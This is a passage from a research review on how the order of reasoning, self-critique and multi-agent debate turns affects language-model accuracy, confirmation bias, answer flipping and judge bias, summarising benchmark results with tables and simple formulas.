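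The main test used Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On a hard version, Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with 19.1% under ordinary reinforcement learning. On an easier version, it reached 81.4%, compared with 79.2%, so any incentive to obscure easy answers did not visibly reduce accuracy.

Much of the gain on the hard version may come from partial credit, because the added term also rewards failed attempts that pass through the right answer on the way. When the researchers removed that credit by applying the term only to chains with correct final answers, the improvement was 24 points instead of 42, which is still a substantial gain from discouraging premature confidence alone.

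Gains on other tasks were smaller. Accuracy on science questions rose by 2.9 to 5.8 points across three model sizes. Of 30 AIME problems, the number solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 11 (36.7%) to 13 (43.3%). On the hard version of Countdown, the share of correct solutions that contained at least one reasoning flaw fell from 23.5% to 9.2%.

The training might help with one-sided reasoning, since it rewards models for keeping their answer open, but Gai and colleagues counted flaws, not reasons for and against. The training also needs questions with known answers. A firm's decision to launch a product has no known answer, so any benefit there would have to carry over from other tasks.

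### Separating the three explanations

Experiments can show that a model settles on an answer early without showing why. Gai and colleagues report that larger Qwen3 models showed more premature confidence even before reinforcement learning, which they interpret as a tendency to commit early that grows with model size. But larger models also know more, and may have found the questions easier.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher intervenes.

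| Design | Early text steers the rest | Prior leaning | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the first step with one that points elsewhere | Final answer often changes | Model returns to its original answer, right or wrong | Model returns to the right answer |
| Force an answer before any reasoning | Often differs from the final answer | Usually matches the final answer, right or wrong | Matches the final answer and is right |
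| Have the model decide first in some runs and reason first in others | Decision can change | Decision stays the same | Decision stays the same |

On this evidence, each explanation is right some of the time. Corrupted steps rarely mattered in grade-school arithmetic because the questions were easy. The probes and the confident wrong answers suggest that models sometimes lean towards an answer before they write out their reasoning. The text also has an influence of its own, since replacing it changed answers on harder questions, and choices in the moral dilemmas changed depending on whether the decision or the reasons came first. How much each factor contributes to an ordinary chain of thought is unknown, partly because researchers have usually tested them on different models and tasks.

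Data like those of Liao and colleagues could separate steering from the other two explanations without any new intervention. A model's 64 solutions to one problem all start from the same prompt and activations, and differ only because the model samples its words at random. If solutions to the same problem end differently depending on how they begin, neither a prior leaning nor the problem's difficulty can be the reason. The reported correlation combines different problems, so testing this would require repeating the calculation within each problem.

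Nearly all these results come from open models, because the experiments require access to activations or the ability to insert text into the model's reasoning. Most of the models have fewer than 35 billion parameters. The one much larger model in Liao and colleagues' benchmark was also the only one unaffected by a bad first step, so the leading systems of late 2026 may not share these weaknesses.

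### The missing test of reasons for and against

Literature searches found no experiment that directly tests crowding out. In such a test, a model would write the case for an option first in half the runs and the case against it first in the rest, and researchers would count the reasons on both sides. An experiment like this may exist in neighboring work, such as studies of forecasting prompts or automated peer review.

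The closest design found is a prompt in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which asks for a set number of arguments about a dilemma or an opinion question. The model is told to start with arguments for the action it agrees with and to let the order reflect its values. The order therefore depends on the model's preference, so the results can't show how order affects the arguments. The human experiments where people listed reasons freely have the same limitation. Because the total is fixed, more arguments for one side also leave fewer for the other.

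Methods from studies of commitment would make the missing test more informative. Before assigning an order, researchers could make the model answer each question immediately to measure which way it leans. They could then interrupt it after each reason to see when its answer settles. If the side that comes first gets more and better reasons whichever way the model leaned, that would be evidence of crowding out. If the favored side gets more reasons in both orders, the leaning caused the imbalance. If the second list is just as long and as good but no longer changes the answer, the opposing reasons came too late to matter.

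## Experiments on models criticizing their own answers

A model has to write an answer before it can criticize it, so a draft-critique-revise loop always puts the objections second. Some prompts impose the same order within a single response. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), a model justifies an answer step by step, argues for a plausible alternative, then makes a final choice and states its confidence in each side.

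The model in the launch example might draft a recommendation to go ahead, then raise fewer or weaker objections to it than it would to someone else's draft. Or it might raise good objections and still recommend the launch. Running this loop can't establish whether order causes either failure, because the objections never come first. Researchers have instead varied who appears to have written the answer, whether the model can still see it, and where the objection comes from.

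### The same error in the model's text and the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the model's own unfinished response, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to flawed steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

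$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's response})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

where $P$ is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own response, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

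These models had the knowledge to fix many of the errors but didn't start correcting them. On school mathematics problems, they wrote nearly three times as many words like "wait", "but" and "however" when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own response. Adding "Wait" after an error in the model's own response cut the blind spot by 89.3%. The models seem to fail because they don't raise an objection, rather than because they don't act on one. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

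Order can't explain the blind spot, because the error comes before any correction in both conditions. The conditions differ in whose turn contains the error. A user's message also calls for a reply, whereas nothing prompts the model to check its own unfinished response. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did ask models for an assessment, and the models still rated code as more correct when it was in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a fresh conversation. Telling the models they had written the code made little difference.

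Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common sets of training examples for ordinary models, the median example contained no correction words. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets cut its blind spot by 76%.

Planted errors probably exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Some of the catches may also have been luck, since a second attempt at a question sometimes goes better anyway.

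### When new evidence contradicts the conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests how models respond to contrary evidence. Each of its 900 conversations gives a model some background rules and a hypothesis, then adds one fact at a time. For example, if heavy blocks are normally on the table and block A is heavy, the model should accept the hypothesis that block A is on the table. If the next fact is that block A is an exception, the model should withdraw that conclusion. The actual conversations use invented names such as "Kitylu" so that models can't rely on what they know about the world. A program works out the correct answer after every update.

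After each new fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the information so far supports the hypothesis. In conversations about default rules, like the one about blocks, it then classifies the new fact as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect. In conversations about inheritance, where members of a category inherit a property from it unless something prevents this, the model answers only the question about the hypothesis.

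Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias by comparing a model's accuracy after confirming and disconfirming updates in cases where its previous answer was "yes". On default rules, GPT-5.1 was right after 97.0% of confirming updates and 3.5% of disconfirming ones, a gap of 93.5 points. The gap was 67 points for GPT-5-mini, 55 for Llama-3.1-70B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. Most models had smaller gaps on inheritance, where GPT-5.1's was 25 points. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 comparisons across nine models, one of which was tested both with and without extended thinking.

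A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists contrary evidence. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% after confirming updates and 0% after disconfirming ones without considering the evidence. Starting from "no" and testing whether the model accepts evidence for the hypothesis could help separate these two explanations, but the measure leaves those cases out.

GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B usually recognized that a disconfirming update weakened the hypothesis but still gave the wrong answer about the hypothesis itself. GPT-5-mini labeled 95.4% of these updates correctly but was right about the hypothesis after only 20.3% of them, so in at least 75% of cases it got the label right and the hypothesis wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, 85.1% of the labels and 14.9% of the answers about the hypothesis were correct.

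Sadhu and colleagues describe these models as knowing that the evidence counts against the hypothesis while still answering "yes". This may overstate the problem, because "unknown" also counts as wrong, and a model that moves from "yes" to "unknown" has at least partly revised its answer. GPT-5-mini, at least, rarely kept an outdated answer. When the correct answer changed between the first and last questions about a hypothesis, it wrongly ended on its initial answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

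### Asking about the evidence before the conclusion

A model that has just answered "no" might label the update as weakening to be consistent with that answer. To check this, Sadhu and colleagues reran the default-rule conversations with six models and asked about the effect of the update first. If the labels reflected an understanding the models had before answering, reversing the questions should have changed the labels little.

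| Model | Bias gap, conclusion first | Bias gap, effect first | Disconfirming updates labeled correctly, conclusion first | Disconfirming updates labeled correctly, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | −0.7 points | 25.9 points | 73.2% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8.2 points | 10.5 points | 88.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.8 points | 8.2 points | 97.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4 points | 30.5 points | 66.5% | 53.3% |
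| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.7 points | 84.0 points | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67.0 points | 81.6 points | 80.3% | 41.4% |

The five models that had shown the bias still showed it, and Gemma-4-26B, which had shown none, became biased. Labels got worse in every model except Gemma-4-E4B, which had never labeled a disconfirming update correctly in the original order.

Sadhu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. In the main text, they suggest that answering about the hypothesis first makes a model work through the problem, which helps it choose the right label. In an appendix, they argue that many of the original labels were justifications after the fact. The second explanation fits Gemma-4-31B, which usually answered "no" correctly and then only had to match the label to that answer. It doesn't fit Qwen3-32B, which in about half of cases got the hypothesis wrong and then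 correctly labeled the update as weakening it. The reversed test covered six models, but not GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, which had the most striking mismatches.

Having the model assess an objection before it restated its conclusion brought no clear benefit in this experiment. But the instructions allowed only one-word answers, so the model wrote no reasoning for whichever question came first. The user, not the model, supplied the contrary evidence, so the experiment resembles the revision step of a critique loop but not the writing of the critique.

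### What changed with reasoning models

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models had limited success correcting their own reasoning without outside checks. That line of research began in 2023, and most models of that period had no special training in extended reasoning.

Reasoning models do much better on some of these tests. In Tsui's experiments their blind spot was small, and for some it was negative, meaning those models recovered from errors in their own text more often than from errors in the user's. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy after a planted error from 11.7% to 84.3%. In DERELAB, it cut Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules from 67 points to less than 1.

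GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had almost no gap on inheritance but a 67-point gap on default rules, so the benefit of reasoning varies with the model and the task. Scalena and colleagues found that much of the rechecking in a response comes after the answer has settled, so the amount of rechecking is a poor guide to whether the model is reconsidering.

### Abandoning correct answers

A model that accepts every objection is no better at self-critique than one that accepts none. Nikeghbal and colleagues had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. A model then answered the same question normally in a fresh session. If it answered correctly, they showed it one of the arguments and asked again. They turned reasoning modes off.

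When shown an argument it had written itself, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. The average across seven models was about 49%, and it was nearly the same whether the arguments were one sentence or ten sentences long. The rate varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Advice about a launch is probably closer to moral disputes, because it depends on judgment and has no answer that the model can verify.

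Arguments from other models were about as effective as a model's own, with average flip rates of 48.6% and 50.2%. The model facing the argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12.0%. The quality of the argument still mattered. One model's flip rate rose by 23.6 points when the researchers used, for each question, the argument that had flipped the most models.

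Telling the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the flip rate in all seven models, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. Apparent authorship can therefore strengthen an objection, and doesn't always make a model defend its first answer.

We can't tell from these results whether the wrong argument changed the model's answer because it came last, since the model never saw it before answering the first time. The argument also came with the hint "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct", and some models might have changed their answers if simply asked again. A 2025 experiment by Kim and Khashabi, cited by Nikeghbal and colleagues, is more relevant to order. It found that models often accepted a counterargument in conversation even when they could pick the right response with both side by side.

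A low flip rate doesn't prove good judgment either. Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't test whether sound arguments could correct wrong answers, so a model that rarely flipped may have detected the flaws in the bad arguments, or it may tend to keep its answer whatever the argument.

### When the first answer holds and when the objection wins

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both kinds of failure in the same model. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded its confidence from its internal probabilities. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers showed the model its first answer in half the conditions and replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half.

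When the advice disagreed, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, the model kept it every time, and its confidence in that answer rose even though it had received no new information.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the model was just copying the visible answer. On a task so easy that the model was always right, they replaced its answer with the wrong one, and it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. The effect also depended on whether the visible answer was presented as the model's own. When it was attributed to another model, Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

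The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. By Bayes' rule, if it is confident in its answer with probability $p$, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option, the odds on its own answer should become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds that the model is right should fall to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1. That is a confidence of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

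When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far too readily. If the adviser was 50% accurate, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%. Ideally, each threshold would equal the adviser's accuracy. On a two-way choice, advice that is right half the time carries no information, so the model should have ignored it. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, and supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far.

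These two biases can offset each other. Compared with an ideal reasoner, the model's confidence in its first answer was 21 points too high when it saw the answer and got no advice, and 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and it got opposing advice. When it saw both the answer and opposing advice, its confidence was only 9 points too high. A critique loop could look well balanced because these biases offset each other, and still go wrong when the model is unusually confident or the objection unusually persuasive.

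These experiments suggest that a model tends to keep its first answer when it can see that the answer is its own, when it was confident in it, and when nothing prompts an explicit objection. It tends to accept the objection when it was unsure, can't see that the answer was its own, or gets a coherent argument on a question whose answer it can't verify. In self-critique, the model writes both the answer and the objection, so apparent authorship could strengthen either one. None of these experiments varied the apparent author of both at once. Kumaran and colleagues also tested bare answers and advice without reasons, mostly on models that are now old.

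### Confidence over repeated rounds

More rounds of critique give a model more chances to raise a decisive objection, but also more chances to defend its answer. The closest available evidence comes from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in pairs over three rounds. After writing each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning.

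Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should average 50%. But the average started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the last speech. In 61.7% of debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance by the end. Differences in ability can't explain this, because the average also rose when models debated identical copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was 50%, their average estimate started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%.

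Part of the rise in confidence may come from what the models had seen most recently. They gave each estimate right after writing a speech and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so they had seen one more speech for their own side. A careful debater would allow for the reply it hadn't seen. Asking a third copy of the model for estimates after it read the same speeches, without writing any, would show whether the confidence comes from arguing a side or from having seen more of its case.

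The estimates are also of the chance of winning, and a model can expect to win with a position it considers false. Unlike a model criticizing its own draft, a debater argues for only one side. When the prompt asked debaters to consider why the opponent might win as well as why they would, their average confidence rose less, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

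## Experiments on agents debating towards a shared answer

A model that criticizes its own draft has to write the draft first, but in a collaborative debate, researchers can change who speaks first. The participants, called agents, may be copies of one model or of several. Two experiments on these debates seem to contradict each other. One found an advantage for the agent that spoke first, and the other found an advantage for the viewpoint that agents read last.

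### One round, turn by turn

Xu and colleagues give an example about keys, the small metal parts that lock a wheel onto a rotating shaft. The question asks what engineers go by when they choose a key's standard dimensions, and the right answer is the diameter of the shaft. Answering alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash got this right, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key. Two copies of the weaker model then debated with the stronger one, which spoke last:

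1. The first weak agent saw only the question and chose the thickness of the key.
2. The second weak agent saw the question and the first agent's answer, and made the same choice.
3. The strong agent saw both answers and agreed with them, without mentioning the diameter of the shaft.

All three agents kept this answer for the remaining three rounds. The final vote was unanimous, but only the first agent had answered independently. The right answer never appeared in the debate.

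This is consistent with crowding out between agents, since the strong agent never wrote the answer it would have given alone. The model may still represent that answer internally. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that yielded to a unanimous majority still represented their original premise in their activations.

### The strong agent first or last

Xu and colleagues formed ten teams by pairing each of five weaker models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with Gemini 3 Flash. Each team had two copies of the weaker model and one of the stronger model, which spoke either first or last. The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

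To measure influence, the researchers compared the final answer $a_F$ with the answers that the strong and weak models gave alone, $a_S$ and $a_W$:

$$\text{strong-agent influence} = P\bigl(a_F = a_S \mid a_S \neq a_W,\ a_F \in \{a_S, a_W\}\bigr)$$

Suppose the two models disagree on 100 questions, and the debates end with the strong model's answer on 60, the weak model's on 30 and some other answer on 10. The strong model's influence is then 60/90, or 67%. In the experiment, about 45% of questions counted towards this measure.

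| Benchmark | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 82.2% | 63.2% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.8% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate level, many fields) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

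The strong agent's influence averaged 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Its influence was higher when it spoke first for all ten teams on all four benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 59 percentage points. Accuracy averaged 68.78% with the strong agent first and 66.43% with it last. Of the 40 combinations of team and benchmark, 30 were more accurate with the strong agent first, eight were less accurate, and two were tied.

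A 21-point difference in influence produced only a 2.3-point difference in accuracy, partly because influence covers just 45% of the questions. The 21-point difference therefore amounts to about nine questions in every 100. If order changed nothing else, the strong agent must have been wrong on at least a third of those nine, or accuracy would have risen more.

The order effect on influence was smaller when the models differed more in ability, shrinking by about 4 points for every additional 10 points between their standalone accuracies.

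### Order or majority pressure?

Xu and colleagues call this result first-speaker bias, but changing the order also changed how much opposition the strong agent faced before it answered. When it spoke last, it had already read two answers from copies of the same weaker model, and those answers probably agreed. When it spoke first, it had no earlier answers to read, and the next agent faced only one opposing answer. The strong agent may therefore have lost influence because it was outnumbered, rather than because it spoke last.

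Majorities can strongly affect these models. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o the answers of four other agents and varied how many were correct. Its accuracy was 5.6% when none were correct, 14.0% with one correct, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In a separate check on GPQA Diamond, the order of the other agents' answers made little difference.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found that majority pressure kept agents from correcting errors independently in logic puzzles. They also found little benefit from changing the "debate order", but this was the order in which agents discussed a puzzle's characters, so the result is not evidence about who should speak first.

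Repetition could matter too. In the debate about keys, the two weak agents gave nearly identical justifications. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) cites evidence that repeating a claim can change which of two conflicting claims a model prefers, even without a social cue.

Speaking early can also be an advantage because it helps create a majority. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose and recommended songs from a list of 48, one agent after another. They saw how many recommendations each song had received but no reasons for them. Even when the researchers shuffled the list for every agent, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did, for 12 of the 13 models. In a three-agent debate, the first speaker might similarly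 win over the second, leaving the third outnumbered.

To separate the effect of order from majority pressure, researchers could first script the weak agents' opening answers and always have the strong agent speak last. The two weak agents would give the same wrong answer in some runs and different wrong answers in others, and a third set of runs would have only one weak agent. Because the strong agent always spoke last, any difference in how often it kept its own answer would come from the opposition it faced.

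In a second experiment, all three agents would write their first answers without seeing the others' and then take turns revising them, with the strong agent going first or last. The strong agent would face the same initial split in both orders, usually two to one when the models disagree. If it still did better when it went first, the order of the revisions would be responsible.

Whether speaking first helps may also depend on the task. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents negotiate meeting times, first speakers often anchored the discussion by proposing times or ruling them out. But their average excess cost over the best possible schedule was 1.84, almost the same as the 1.86 for later speakers. Speaking first mainly affected how much private information agents revealed.

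### Making the last speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues tried to offset the strong agent's disadvantage by changing its instructions. They told it to be low in agreeableness, to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning, and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. In the high-agreeableness version, they told an agent to accommodate the others and favor compromise. The strong agent spoke last in all of these debates.

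| Instructions | Strong-agent influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong agent more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weak agents more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Weak agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered about 45% of the influence and 70% of the accuracy it had lost by speaking last. In the debate about keys, the strong agent now answered "the diameter of the shaft" and criticized the other two answers. Both weak agents switched to the right answer in the second round.

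Giving the strong agent more influence didn't always improve accuracy, because the weak agents were sometimes right when it was wrong. Also making the weak agents more agreeable raised the strong agent's influence by another 3 points but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the weak agents contribute useful information. They also cite the fact that even with the strong agent last and no special instructions, the debates were more accurate than the strong model alone (66.43% compared with 62.32%).

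This comparison doesn't isolate the weak agents' contribution, because the strong agent also had four chances to answer in a debate and only one when alone. Hao and colleagues tested how much reconsidering helps without debate. When five copies of GPT-4o reconsidered their answers without seeing each other's, the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 76.22% to 77.35%. It rose to the same figure when they could read each other's reasoning. The extra turns don't affect the comparison between speaking orders, since the agents had the same number of turns in both.

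The researchers didn't test the low-agreeableness prompt with the strong agent speaking first. If it helped there too, its benefit would come from making a capable model resist weaker ones in general, not from correcting an order effect.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. Xu and colleagues tried a shorter prompt with one team, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that assigned a level of agreeableness but didn't explain how to behave. When it assigned the strong agent low agreeableness, the team's accuracy was 74.2%, no better than the 74.4% it reached without any such prompt.

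### Reordering answers that already exist

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, tested the effect of presentation order. Each agent first solved a problem independently. All the agents then read the others' solutions in an order set by the researchers and updated their answers at the same time. In one arrangement, called Truth Last, the correct solutions came last.

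With ten agents and one round of debate, Truth Last raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a logic task from 41.2% with the usual fixed order to 64.0%. It raised a 7B DeepSeek model's accuracy on a geometry task from 65.2% to 89.6%. Other models gained much less. GPT-4o-mini went from 87.2% to 90.4% on the logic task, and Qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%. On a set of mathematics problems, no model gained more than 6.6 points.

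Truth Last isn't practical, because arranging the solutions requires knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried putting the majority's answer last. This helped in most cases, by up to 9.6 points, but it could make results worse when the majority was wrong.

Another experiment shows how strong this recency effect can be. Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to each of three logic questions. They showed Qwen2.5-7B one group first, then gradually added solutions from the other group after it. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the right answer.

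| Solutions shown, in order | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 40 correct, then 10 incorrect | 50% | 52% | 20% |
| 40 correct, then 40 incorrect | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 40 incorrect | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 40 incorrect, then 10 correct | 62% | 94% | 52% |
| 40 incorrect, then 40 correct | 94% | 100% | 78% |

With 40 solutions on each side, reversing the order changed almost every result. Ten late solutions also overturned a four-to-one majority about half the time or more. Majority pressure can't explain either result. When correct and incorrect solutions to the first question alternated, the model nearly always adopted the last answer it read. Its accuracy was 100% with one solution, 6% with two, 94% with three and 4% with four.

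This is position weighting, in the direction that the belief-adjustment model predicts for complex items. But the evidence for such an extreme effect comes from three selected questions and small models. Hao and colleagues also found that the order of other agents' answers made little difference, which suggests that the effect isn't universal.

### How both results can hold

Zhang and colleagues changed only what agents read last, while Xu and colleagues also changed what the agents wrote. If the strong agent speaks last but immediately adopts the weak agents' answer, the right answer never appears in the debate, so recency can't help it.

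Let $r$ be the probability that the strong agent states its own answer on its first turn. Let $u$ be the probability that this answer wins if the agent states it, and $v$ the probability that it wins if the agent doesn't. Then

$$\text{influence} = r\,u + (1-r)\,v$$

Speaking last can reduce a strong agent's influence even when late messages are more persuasive, as an example with invented probabilities shows. When the agent speaks first, it answers independently, so the probability $r$ that it states its own answer is close to 1. If that answer, once stated, wins with probability $u$ = 0.80, the agent's influence is about 80%. When the agent speaks last, recency might raise $u$ to 0.90. But if it states its own answer only 60% of the time, and that answer wins only 10% of the time when the agent doesn't state it, its influence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, or 58%.

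Xu and colleagues recorded every agent's answer in every round, so one could estimate $r$ from their data by comparing the strong agent's first answer in the debate with the answer it gives alone. Measuring recency would also require having a fresh model read the messages from a finished debate in different orders.

The two experiments also used different models and tasks, which might explain some of the difference in their results. Zhang and colleagues' agents had all written an answer before reading anyone else's, and this might have made them harder to sway.

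### How often agents change an answer they have written

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studies debates in which every agent writes an answer before reading the others'. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 multiple-choice opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. The agents ran on three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines.

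Across the six kinds of group, agents ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. When told to be friendly, agents reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But in groups of two, they switched options on only about 4% to 5% of turns.

One possible reason is that stating an answer makes a model more likely to repeat it. Given only the question, Qwen3.8-27B assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it would later choose. After it had answered and joined the debate, the probability was 93.0%. Qian attributes the increase to stating an answer. However, the model reasoned before choosing its answer but not before either probability was measured, so the increase may partly reflect that reasoning. The later input also included the other agent's messages.

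The agents may also have had little reason to switch options. Even without instructions about tone, 65% to 92% of replies strongly agreed with the message they answered. When an agent faced disagreement and strongly agreed with the criticism, it switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group. Each group had only 16 to 20 such cases.

Answers are much less stable in other settings. Hao and colleagues studied questions on which copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, and 37% of answers changed when the agents reconsidered without seeing each other's answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% then changed to match another agent's once the agents saw the other answers. The share that changed without outside influence depended heavily on the model, at 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

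*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of models with groups of people and found that the models moved more strongly towards their peers' choices than the people did. But an agent's initial private choice still influenced its later ones.

### Forcing agents to disagree

Qian also tested whether stronger opposition would change more answers. In debates between two agents from different developers, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent then replied with no special instruction. Qian compared 300 of these cases with the same debates run without the private instruction.

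Forced opposition changed the tone of the replies much more than the answers. It raised the share of replies in which agents reported leaning towards disagreement from 25.7% to 76.0%, and lowered the share in which they reported strong agreement from 50.0% to 6.3%. Agents that faced forced opposition changed their answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without it, a difference of about four cases in 300.

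Some agents did endorse their own earlier statements less strongly after a forced opposing argument. Qian measured this in two of the models on a scale from 1 to 7, with neutral filler text as the comparison. Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.76 after the filler and 5.54 after the opposing argument. Inkling's averages were nearly the same, at 6.99 and 6.79.

Forcing disagreement therefore ensures that someone writes an opposing case, but the case may not affect the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents that received it were wrong to keep their answers, because opinion questions have no correct option and an agent told to oppose a conclusion may have only weak arguments against it. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools, so that an objection can contain something the other agent didn't already know, but leaves this for future experiments.

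## Experiments on debates decided by a judge

In Qian's experiments, agents rarely gave up an answer, even when they faced forced opposition. In a judged debate, neither side has to give up its answer, because the judge picks the winner. Some model judges have favored the debater who speaks second, while an experiment with 369 people found an advantage for the one who speaks first. In several of these experiments, another factor varied along with speaking order and could explain the result.

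### What the second speaker gains

In a three-round debate where each debater speaks once per round, simultaneous turns let each debater answer the opponent's first two speeches but not the last. With sequential turns, the second speaker can answer all three, because they see the opponent's speech in each round before giving their own, while the first speaker can still answer only two.

The second speaker therefore gets one more rebuttal than the first, and their closing speech goes unanswered. The difference is always one speech, so it should matter most in short debates. In a one-round debate, only the second speaker can reply. Kovařík and Carey's theorem on speaking last describes the strategic side of this advantage.

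With either kind of turn, the judge also reads one debater's words last in each round, which can help or hurt that debater depending on whether the judge favors earlier or later arguments.

### Early tests with model judges

Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that model judges systematically preferred either the first or the second answer in a debate. They recommended judging each question twice, with the order swapped. According to Kenton and colleagues, the correct answer always came first when Khan and colleagues used only one order. Without the second judgment, a judge that always picked the first answer would therefore have scored 100%.

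Kenton and colleagues instead chose at random which answer came first. When they added a second debate in the reverse order for each question, average accuracy didn't change significantly and its variance fell slightly. They concluded that randomizing the order was enough. That is right for average accuracy, but the test couldn't have detected a bias, because one random order and both orders together have the same expected accuracy however strongly the judge prefers one position. Their judges did often prefer one position, more strongly in debates than when answering questions directly. Randomizing cancels out this preference over many questions, but each verdict still depends partly on the order chosen for that debate.

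Their comparison of turn styles has a similar weakness. Judges were about as accurate with sequential turns as with simultaneous ones, and Kenton and colleagues inferred that the second speaker's potential advantage was unimportant. But suppose the correct side speaks second in half the debates. If $a$ is the accuracy without any advantage and $d$ is the boost from speaking second, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + d) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - d) = a$$

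With $a$ = 70% and $d$ = 10 points, the judge is right 80% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. Average accuracy is still 70%, even though the second speaker wins 60% of the debates. Detecting the advantage requires counting how often the second speaker wins.

### Debates on subjective questions

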